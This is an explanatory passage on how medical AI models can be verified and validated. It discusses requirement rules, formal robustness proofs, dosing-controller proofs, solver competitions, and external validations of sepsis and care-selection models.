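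### Requirements known before training

Sometimes people know in advance that certain outputs must be wrong. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, give the example of models that predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. Anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six, so the predicted risk must never fall as the period gets longer.

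They tested this on people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who were at least 40 when they joined and had no history of diabetes. They trained a separate model for each of the ten periods, a common approach, using 18 characteristics of each person and four types of algorithm. With logistic regression and random forests, two of the simpler types, about 20% of people received predictions that broke the rule at least once. With neural networks and XGBoost, which builds its prediction from many small decision trees, the figure was over 99%. Greater accuracy did not mean fewer violations, since random forests had the fewest and were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

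The consequences are probably less serious than the percentages make them seem, because any decrease in predicted risk counts as a violation. A risk of 4.1% at six years and 4.0% at seven would count, even though no doctor would treat the two differently. Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that the direct effect on patients is probably limited in this case. They also list known remedies, such as models whose predictions can't fall over time.

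The example is still a strong answer to the objection. Checking the rule takes only the model's own predictions, so nobody has to wait ten years to see who develops diabetes. One violation is enough to show that the model breaks the requirement, just as one wrong dose was enough for the calculator. This is verification in the strictest sense, and it applies to each patient separately. Kästner agrees that such rules exist and calls them partial specifications. If the maker has built the rule into the model, the next patient's predictions can still be wrong in many other ways, but they cannot break the rule.

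These rules remain partial specifications because a useless model can satisfy them. A model that gave everyone a 1% risk for one year, 2% for two years and so on would never break the diabetes rule. There may also be fewer such rules for an image model. A developer can require that the collapsed-lung model's flag doesn't depend on the label in the corner of the image that identifies the X-ray machine. Software tools can test or even prove some properties of this kind, but such rules don't specify which X-rays the model should flag.

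Giunchiglia and colleagues want developers to write down whatever rules they know before collecting data, partly because the data can violate those rules too. In a set of driving videos they examined, some human labels contradicted the rules, for example by describing a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Training on such labels teaches the model errors that the rest of the system must then correct.

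### Asking patients and doctors what they need

Other requirements have to come from the people the system affects. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, 2026) describes how the EU-funded RadioVal project collected them. RadioVal is testing AI that uses MRI scans to predict how a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. The team consulted 148 people through a survey, focus groups, workshops and interviews. Forty were patients or carers, and the rest included doctors, AI developers, ethicists and hospital managers.

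The team drafted 218 requirements from these discussions, the project's grant agreement and the relevant law, and kept 184. Validation in this project mostly means asking participants whether the written requirements capture what they want, at the start and again when they try prototypes. Verification means checking that the finished system meets the technical requirements derived from the written requirements. Workshops led the team to revise 116 requirements significantly, which suggests that the first drafts often missed what people meant.

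The article's examples of requirements that the team could verify directly are encrypted storage of account details, a limit on how long a login takes and a logout button in the same place on every page. These concern the software around the model. The requirement to test the tool on at least 2,700 cases concerns the model itself, but it sets the amount of evidence, not how accurate the predictions must be. Other requirements are worthy but hard to test, such as a patient's wish to understand "at all times" which treatments are available, which Boehm would probably have rejected as written.

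The team disagreed most about the requirement that the tool's predictions shouldn't be biased between patients of different races. Of the five experts who rated its priority, three called it essential and two rated it much lower because the available training data lacked information on race. Without that information nobody can verify the requirement either, so a sound clinical need can be left out of the part of the specification that gets tested.

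Patients didn't set the priorities themselves, because the team thought the technical wording would make that difficult, and the participants were a convenience sample with few policymakers or insurers. Dantas also acknowledges that it is hard to show that better requirements improve clinical results, since many later decisions about design and data come between the two. The project shows that a team can collect clinical requirements on a large scale, but not that a model built from them serves patients better.

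A maker can still turn part of validation into a testable requirement by consulting users. Suppose emergency radiologists tell the maker of the collapsed-lung model that they would accept three false alarms for every true one, but not five. If 2 in every 100 X-rays show a collapse and sensitivity is 0.90, that ratio requires a specificity of about 0.945. The maker can write that number into the specification, and the present model, with a specificity of 0.90, would fail. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower the sensitivity, which has almost no room to fall. The maker would have to improve the model or go back to the radiologists, but it would know about the problem before the sale.

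### When radiologists disagree about the answer

All the figures for the collapsed-lung model depend on the panel having been right. Kaestner's slides list unreliable ground truth, including human disagreement, among the reasons correctness is a weak notion for learned models. Unreliable ground truth can change whether a model meets its specification.

Suppose the three radiologists label each X-ray by majority vote. They split on 12 of the 200 X-rays labelled as collapsed, and no later CT scan settled those cases. They also split on 12 of the 200 labelled as not collapsed. The model flagged 4 of the 12 split cases in each group. Three reasonable rules for counting the votes then give different results for the same model on the same X-rays.

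| Rule for calling an X-ray "collapsed" | Collapsed lungs | Found by the model | Sensitivity | Wilson lower bound | Meets 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three radiologists | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.851 | Yes |
| All three radiologists | 188 | 176 | 0.94 | 0.892 | Yes |
| Any one radiologist | 212 | 184 | 0.87 | 0.816 | No |

Only 24 of the 400 X-rays were in dispute. The Wilson interval doesn't account for disputed labels, because it treats every label as correct and covers only chance variation in which patients were sampled. The specification therefore has to name the rule for settling disputes, along with the number and experience of the radiologists, before anyone runs the test, so that the maker can't choose whichever rule lets the model pass.

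Fixing the rule makes verification possible again, but the maker can then verify only that the model agrees with the panel. If the panel were wrong about 5% of X-rays at random, a model that identified collapsed lungs perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.95. A model that had learned the panel's habits, including its mistakes, could score higher.

A CT scan is a better oracle, but doctors don't order one for everybody. Patients who have a CT scan are often sicker or have more puzzling X-rays, so testing the model only on them would give a misleading estimate of its accuracy in everyone else. Statisticians call this verification bias, where "verification" means confirming a patient's diagnosis. Scanning all 400 patients would avoid it but would expose many people to radiation they don't need.

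Whether a lung has collapsed is a fact that a scan can reveal. Tumour grades, which pathologists assign from a tumour's appearance under a microscope, are categories that pathologists defined, and two experts can grade a borderline tumour differently without either being mistaken. The developers of a grading model can still specify how often it must agree with a named panel. But no later test can establish the correct grade for a borderline tumour, so the objection that nobody can write down the right output is strongest for these cases.

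## Which parts of a medical AI system can be verified

Most of the code in the collapsed-lung product is ordinary software. Before the network receives an X-ray, a program opens the file and rescales the image. Afterwards, other programs compare the score with the threshold, move the X-ray up the queue and show the radiologist a flag. The objection that nobody can specify the right output applies to the network, but developers can write exact specifications for everything around it. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) points out that regulators scrutinize the training data and the training procedure as well as the final implementation, because all three shape the product.

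### Data handling and preprocessing

X-ray machines store brightness on different scales. A 12-bit image uses values from 0 to 4,095, and a 14-bit image uses values from 0 to 16,383. If the network expects numbers between 0 and 1, the specification can require the program to divide each value by the largest one the format allows. A stored value of 1,024 should then become about 0.25 in a 12-bit image and about 0.06 in a 14-bit image. If the program always divides by 4,095, 14-bit images come out four times too bright. A test on one 14-bit file would reveal this error without a radiologist, but an accuracy study at hospitals with 12-bit machines would not.

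Developers can check data handling just as exactly. A short program can confirm that no patient number appears in both the training and the test data. It will miss a patient who has different numbers at two hospitals, and it can't check whether the labels are right.

### The training pipeline and the hospital's copy

The training pipeline is the set of programs that load the data, train the network and choose the threshold. A tester can confirm that the threshold program reads only the tuning data, and that training twice with the same data, settings and random numbers produces the same network. Another common check is to train on ten X-rays and see whether the network memorises them. If it can't, the pipeline probably has a bug, such as adjusting the network's weights in the wrong direction. But a network can also memorise wrong labels, so this check would not reveal labels attached to the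 wrong X-rays.

A training pipeline that passes all its checks can still produce networks that behave differently from one another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. For each network, they counted the images, out of 100, for which a solver could prove that slight changes to the pixels would not alter the network's answer. At one size of change, the average count was 54, with a standard deviation of 29 across networks. The maker of a medical model therefore has to test the particular network it will release.

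The copy installed at the hospital needs its own check against the developers' copy. Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster, which shifts the scores slightly. Suppose the specification allows a difference of 0.001 in the score but requires the same flag. With a threshold of 0.3, an X-ray that scores 0.3004 on the developers' copy and 0.2997 on the hospital's copy is within the allowed difference, but only the developers' copy flags it. The maker must either decide how many such changes it will accept or repeat the accuracy test on the hospital's copy.

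Solvers can sometimes prove that rounding a network's numbers won't change its answer. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested a digit-reading network with one layer rounded by about as much as 8-bit storage would require. They proved that the answer would stay the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 may also be safe, but the method couldn't prove it. The method also doesn't yet model the whole-number arithmetic that some chips use.

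### The queue, the screen and the fallback rules

The specification might require an X-ray to keep its place in the queue, marked "not analysed", if the software can't read the file or hasn't produced a score within two minutes. A tester can verify this by supplying a damaged file or switching off the server. Human factors testing is needed to find out whether radiologists understand that "not analysed" differs from "no flag".

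The software moves flagged X-rays ahead of the others, so a patient whose collapsed lung the model misses may wait longer than before the hospital bought it. A fallback rule can limit this harm by sending any X-ray that has waited 60 minutes to the front of the queue, whatever its score. Testers can verify this rule exactly, and it works no matter how poorly the model performs. Doctors still have to judge whether 60 minutes is safe, and the software can't make anyone open the X-ray.

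Other fallbacks are harder to verify because they depend on recognising an unusual image. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Metal implants from earlier surgery can make a ligament look unfamiliar, and the system should then ask for human review. If it asks too often, staff may start to ignore it (alarm fatigue). A tester can verify that a high "unfamiliarity" score triggers a review, but can only measure how often the right scans get high scores, as with the flags themselves.

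### The maker's own tools

Makers also depend on software that hospitals never see, such as labelling programs, the library that trains the network and the script that calculates confidence limits. ISO 13485 requires device makers to validate the software they use in their quality system, with effort in proportion to the risk. "Validate" is the right word because makers are checking whether a tool suits their purpose.

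The confidence-limit script is easy to test against known answers, such as the Wilson bound of 0.851 for 180 collapsed lungs found out of 200. A script that used the Clopper–Pearson method by mistake would return a slightly lower bound and fail a model that meets its specification. The training library is far too large for a device maker to check completely, so it is practical to keep to one version and test the functions the pipeline uses.

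### Proving a property of the network

Formal verification, in the sense of mathematical proof, can also apply to the network itself. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which for the collapsed-lung model would be

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{flag}(x')=\mathrm{flag}(x)\qquad\text{for every } x'$$

Here *x* is one particular X-ray and *x′* is any altered version of it. The left-hand side means that no pixel has changed by more than *ε*. If the property holds, no such change can switch the flag on or off.

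A tiny network shows how a solver proves this. Its input is two pixels, both 0.5 in the original image. With *ε* set to 0.1, each pixel can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One hidden unit subtracts the second pixel from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The score is 0.5 minus the sum of the two units' outputs, and the system raises a flag at 0.2 or above. The original image scores 0.5, so it gets a flag.

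The solver starts with a rough bound. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit gives between 0 and 0.2. If both gave 0.2, the score would be 0.1 and the flag would turn off, so this bound doesn't prove that the flag stays on. But the two units can't both be positive, because only one pixel can be brighter than the other. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases, one where the first pixel is at least as bright as the second and one where the second is at least as bright as the first. In both cases one unit gives zero and the score is at least 0.3, so the flag stays on for every allowed change, including those nobody tested.

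Networks in use have thousands of such units or more, and each one that could be in either of two states doubles the number of possible cases. Twenty undecided units give more than a million cases. Good solvers calculate tighter bounds so that they can rule out most cases without examining them. They either produce a proof, find a counterexample (an altered image that gets a different answer), or run out of time without a verdict.

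A proof of local robustness doesn't show whether the model's original answer was right. If the model misses a collapsed lung, the proof guarantees that it will still miss it after small changes to the X-ray. The proof also covers only the chosen X-ray and images very similar to it, so proofs for 200 test X-rays don't cover the next patient's.

The distance *ε* is usually tiny. Image researchers often allow each pixel to change by 1 or 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A new scanner that makes every image 10% brighter would change a pixel of 200 by 20, ten times the limit of 2. An X-ray showing a disease that was absent from the test data is further away still. Engineers can replace the simple distance with realistic changes, as VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging* tutorial does for scanner noise, contrast and the uneven brightness of MRI scans. The proof then covers those changes, up to the limits the engineers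 specified.

### Proofs for medical systems

The most complete medical example controls doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood rises too high. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to choose a dose every 12 hours. Its inputs are the drug's concentration, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property they set out to prove is

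$$c + r\,f(c)\le C \qquad\text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C$$

where *c* is the concentration now, *f(c)* the dose the network chooses, *r* the most that one unit of drug can raise the concentration, and *C* the safe limit. If the limit is 20 and the concentration is 14, the next dose may add no more than 6.

A solver checks this for the network, and a separate program for checking mathematical proofs extends the result over time. If the concentration is within the limit when the patient takes a dose, it stays within the limit at the peak. By the next dose, the drug from earlier doses is declining, so the concentration is still within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose. The guarantee holds for adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, provided the equations describe their bodies.

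The equations are the weak point because they treat the body as a single container and assume that the patient swallows the drug. Doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof therefore verifies the controller against a description that doesn't fit the drug's main use. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. A network that gave everyone a trace of vancomycin would also satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated.

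Insulin controllers raise the same problem, because the specification has to require that the controller keep blood sugar from going too high as well as too low. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) considers what a designer might do when the proof for such a controller fails. One repair is to lower the maximum dose, but this may create new faults.

Networks that analyze images are harder to verify because an image contains far more numbers than a dosing network's five inputs. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, examined a network that outlines kidneys on three-dimensional scans. Even for a scan of 32 by 32 by 32 points, the network must classify each of 32,768 points as kidney or background. Very small changes to the scan did not alter the outline, but changing fewer than 3% of the points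 could alter up to 20% of it. They trained the network on a public dataset, so the result doesn't show how robust any product is.

For larger networks that outline structures on lung X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. They run the network on many randomly altered inputs and calculate a range that should contain its outputs. In a test on an object detector, they used 9,230 samples for each property. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way would then give outputs inside the range. This guarantee could suit random scanner noise, but it doesn't rule out a rare harmful change that an exact proof would have found.

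Another statistical method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the model's most common answer. *CalCErt* (2026) extends similar guarantees from a medical image model's answers to its calibration.

### How much the solvers can handle

A yearly competition shows the current limits of verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with either a proof or a counterexample. Most of the image classifiers took images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. The largest network had 138 million parameters and took full-sized photographs, but some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. CheXNet, the chest X-ray network that *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*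 (2026) uses as an example, has 121 layers.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One set of competition problems used networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Those trained to withstand changes of 2 levels per pixel were right about 84% of the time, and those trained for 8 levels about 57%. For the 8-level networks, the solver could confirm for only about 35% of photographs that the answer was right and would stay right after any allowed change. A hospital would probably choose a model that detects more collapsed lungs over one whose properties are easier to prove.

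The solvers are software too, and they make mistakes. The tool in fourth place gave 94 incorrect or unsupported results, and even the winner gave one. Rounding causes some disagreements, because many solvers treat the network's numbers as exact while the network runs with a limited number of digits. The developers of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. A device maker that wanted to include a proof in its file would have to validate the solver as it does its other tools, for example on problems with known answers.

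### Whether "verified AI" is correct AI

Medical guides sometimes overstate what these proofs establish. Winkler and colleagues describe "verified AI" as a process that uses formal methods to "ensure the correctness and reliability of AI systems", and add that developers can use it to detect and eliminate errors.

A proof establishes only the property that someone specified. For the vancomycin controller, that property is an upper limit on the drug's concentration, and for an image classifier it is usually that small changes to the image don't alter the answer. Neither property guarantees the right dose or diagnosis. After finding a counterexample, developers still have to retrain or restrict the network and then check it again.

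Winkler and colleagues concede that formal methods may be impractical for complex systems and that statistical approaches may have to replace them. They recommend stating the purpose, collecting data for internal and external validation, and reporting the errors. This procedure is sensible, but it includes no formal proof, and a hospital that read "verified AI" in a brochure would need to ask which property the maker had verified.

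### Tests that need no right answer

Developers can test a network on unlabelled X-rays by comparing its answers with each other. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Doubling a patient's weight should double the dose from the ward's calculator if the age stays the same. Rotating an X-ray by 2 degrees should not change whether the network flags it.

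Suppose the developers run the collapsed-lung model on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, rotate each by 2 degrees and run it again. If the flag changes for 300 of them, one of the two answers for each of those X-rays must be wrong, because the patient's lung is the same. The developers then know that at least 300 of the 20,000 answers are wrong, without paying a radiologist. They can write a limit into the specification, such as changes in no more than 1% of X-rays, which this model would fail at 3%.

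The test can't detect errors that persist after the change. A model that misses a collapsed lung at both angles passes. The first version of the dose calculator, which gave children half the dose they needed, would also pass the weight test. A rotation test works on networks of any size, but unlike a proof, it covers only the angles the developers try.

Doctors need to approve the image changes used to test whether a model's answer stays the same. Air around a collapsed lung often gathers at the top of the chest when a patient is upright, so cropping the top of an X-ray can remove the evidence. Flipping an X-ray from left to right keeps the collapse but puts the heart on the wrong side. Developers who require the same answer after either change might be enforcing a mistake.

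### Arguments that connect the evidence

The maker now has file tests, fallback tests, accuracy figures and perhaps a proof, but none of them alone shows that the product is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. For the collapsed-lung model, the main claim might be that the software doesn't dangerously delay anyone's diagnosis. One supporting claim would be that the model rarely misses a large collapse, with the sensitivity study as evidence. Another would be that a missed patient never drops too far down the queue, supported by the test of the 60-minute rule and the doctors' reasons for choosing 60 minutes. A reviewer can then see which claims rest on verification, which rest on judgement, and which have no support.

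AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers the machine-learned component. Its stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, model verification and deployment. Each safety requirement should trace back to a hazard in the whole system.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied it to the AI Clinician. This research system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that has led to organ failure. It learned from past patients' records by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the decisions that lead to the most reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative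 if not.

Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so nobody could specify the right dose. Festor and colleagues instead used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that looked clearly dangerous. They then counted how often doctors had made them among 984,269 recorded treatment decisions.

| Hazard | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the dangerous decision |
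|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, with no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, with the maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the body, with no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, with the maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician recommended the dangerous decision less often than doctors for three of the hazards, and the difference for the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained system's estimated value,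 a measure based on expected reward, was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. It fell partly because the new reward included the penalties.

The researchers could test for the hazards even though a full specification was impossible. If the requirement is that the system must never recommend these hazardous decisions, it failed 18,929 times. But the counts come from the training data, so they don't show how the retrained system would treat new patients.

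A penalty in training makes a decision rarer, whereas an ordinary rule placed after the network could block it every time, and testers could verify the rule exactly. But the rule would sometimes be wrong, because some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may knowingly leave low blood pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably include such patients, which would make some of the "dangerous" decisions deliberate and reasonable.

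The researchers did not carry out AMLAS's deployment testing, and they relied on the original study of the system for the quality of the data. They also name hazards they had not yet included, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. An assurance case for hospital use would need claims and evidence for those hazards too, and a clinician would have to decide when the list of hazards was long enough.

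## Models that meet their specification and fail patients

Hospitals have used models that did roughly what their developers designed them to do and still served patients badly. The best-documented examples are a model that chose patients for extra care, one that warned of sepsis, and one that screened for eye disease. The developers' accuracy tests relied on assumptions about the target, the patients or the workflow that did not hold in real use.

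### A model that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so they use software to help choose who gets in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used commercial model at a large academic hospital. The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring in the top 3% for its programme and asked family doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

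The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results at the same score, so the gap didn't come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

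The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including the difficulty of reaching care on a low income, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, and making its predictions more accurate would not fix this. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

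External validation would have missed this if the evaluators had scored the model on cost, which was the usual measure. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The bias extended beyond one hospital. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed it in national data on more than 3.5 million patients.

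Cost seemed a reasonable target. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already hold the data, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. In the model trained on total cost, the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and 14.1% of them were Black. In the model trained on the number of active chronic illnesses, the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of spending, and 26.7% were Black. A model trained on avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, fell between the two. Each model predicted the other targets reasonably well, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would have had little reason to prefer one.

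The choice of what to predict depends on what the programme is for, which is a question for validation. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent sudden crises and increase some kinds of spending, so even a health system that wanted to save money might do better to predict avoidable costs. They don't establish which patients would benefit most, because they assume, as the health systems did, that the sickest would. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and illness, which cut the bias by 84% on one measure.

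Doctors' judgement corrected only a small part of the problem. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

An image model's score can also be misleading when the reference standard is wrong. Boman's *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data* (2023) describes a pilot system that outlined tumours in the adrenal glands on CT scans. Its developers scored it by how far its outlines overlapped with those drawn by radiologists, where 1 is a perfect match. The median score was 0.89, but several scans scored zero. Another radiologist reviewed those scans and found that the main cause was the first radiologists' drawing software, which sometimes confused the left and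 right glands. On some scans the model had done better than the reference standard. Boman concludes that such a score measures how well an algorithm imitates its human labels, which is different from how well it does its job.

### The same model in different hospitals

Even when the target is right, a model's flags can mean different things in two hospitals. The share of flags that are right, the positive predictive value, follows from sensitivity, specificity and the share *p* of patients who have the condition:

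$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The collapsed-lung model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, so in the emergency department, where 2% of chest X-rays show a collapse, 15.5% of its flags are correct. In a unit for serious chest injuries, where 10% might show one, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, would be correct. The model would need a specificity of about 0.982 to reach 50% in the emergency department. An unflagged X-ray is less reassuring in the injuries unit, though, because 1 in 82 unflagged patients there would have a collapsed lung, compared with about 1 in 440 in the emergency department.

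The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, but they often vary from place to place. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c statistic of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

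In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Its c statistic was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors had already noticed.

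Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the US government's and left out scores from after doctors had stepped in. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic's model predicted the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, but hospitals wanted an earlier warning.

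Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, using one definition of sepsis. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

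| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its c statistics were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The differences between sites still matter to anyone installing it. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, probably far fewer. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that each consisted only of a large specialist hospital, where patients' illnesses tend to be more complicated.

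The last row of the table affects how to read the others. Epic advises against relying on the score in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who met the definition of sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, as the FDA's draft guidance suggests for images that software rejects, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

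In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They scored it against three definitions of sepsis commonly used for research, hospital quality reports and public health statistics. Across the same 198,494 visits, the c statistics were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. If a specification had required a c statistic of 0.87 without defining sepsis, the model would have met it under two definitions and failed it under the third.

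Different definitions may also help explain why results for the first version vary so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. According to Dutta and colleagues, the 0.47 came from researchers who counted only scores from before treatment began. The same team had measured 0.62 without that restriction.

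### Whether any model is ever "validated"

Results like these support the argument of Van Calster and colleagues that no prediction model is simply validated, because each study describes one setting at one time. They cite a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model separated malignant from benign tumours better at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, than at other centres, where 10% did. Another example is a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, which had a c statistic of 0.78 on its test data. The c statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, pain, recent falls and similar factors. When they also matched patients on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The model had apparently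 relied heavily on how the hospital handled patients it suspected of having a fracture, and another hospital may handle them differently.

Regulators who accept all of this still have to decide whether a company can sell its device, because leaving the question open has the same effect as refusing. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of IDx-DR, software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, set the standard in advance. Their trial would succeed if sensitivity exceeded 75% and specificity exceeded 77.5%. Eye specialists had reached sensitivities of 33% to 73% under similar conditions. The FDA authorised the software for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of the eye disease.

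Van Calster and colleagues deny that validity is a lasting property of a model. This is partly compatible with ISO 9000, which ties validation to one specific intended use and so doesn't require anyone to claim that a product will work everywhere and for ever. The two positions conflict when the intended use is broad. "Adults in emergency departments" covers thousands of departments, and the maker of the collapsed-lung model will have tested it in only a few. A regulator that authorises the model is assuming that the rest are similar enough.

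Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a hospital starts using a model, and they don't propose waiting for certainty either. Local validation moves some of the work from the regulator to the hospital, which may not have enough staff or patients to do it.

### Silent trials and local checks

A hospital can test a model on its own patients without exposing them to its mistakes. In a silent trial, the model runs on every new patient but doctors can't see its results, which the hospital later compares with what happened. Dutta and colleagues did this with the sepsis model from March to August 2024. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it would have raised an alert in 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find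 one with sepsis.

Keeping the results hidden also gives a cleaner measure of accuracy. Doctors who see an alert may order more blood cultures and antibiotics for that patient. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, so the alerts could help to create the cases they appear to predict. The four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts, so the researchers couldn't hide the new ones. They checked that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Van Calster and colleagues explain that alerts can also make a useful model look worse than it is. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the patient stays well and the alert counts as a false alarm.

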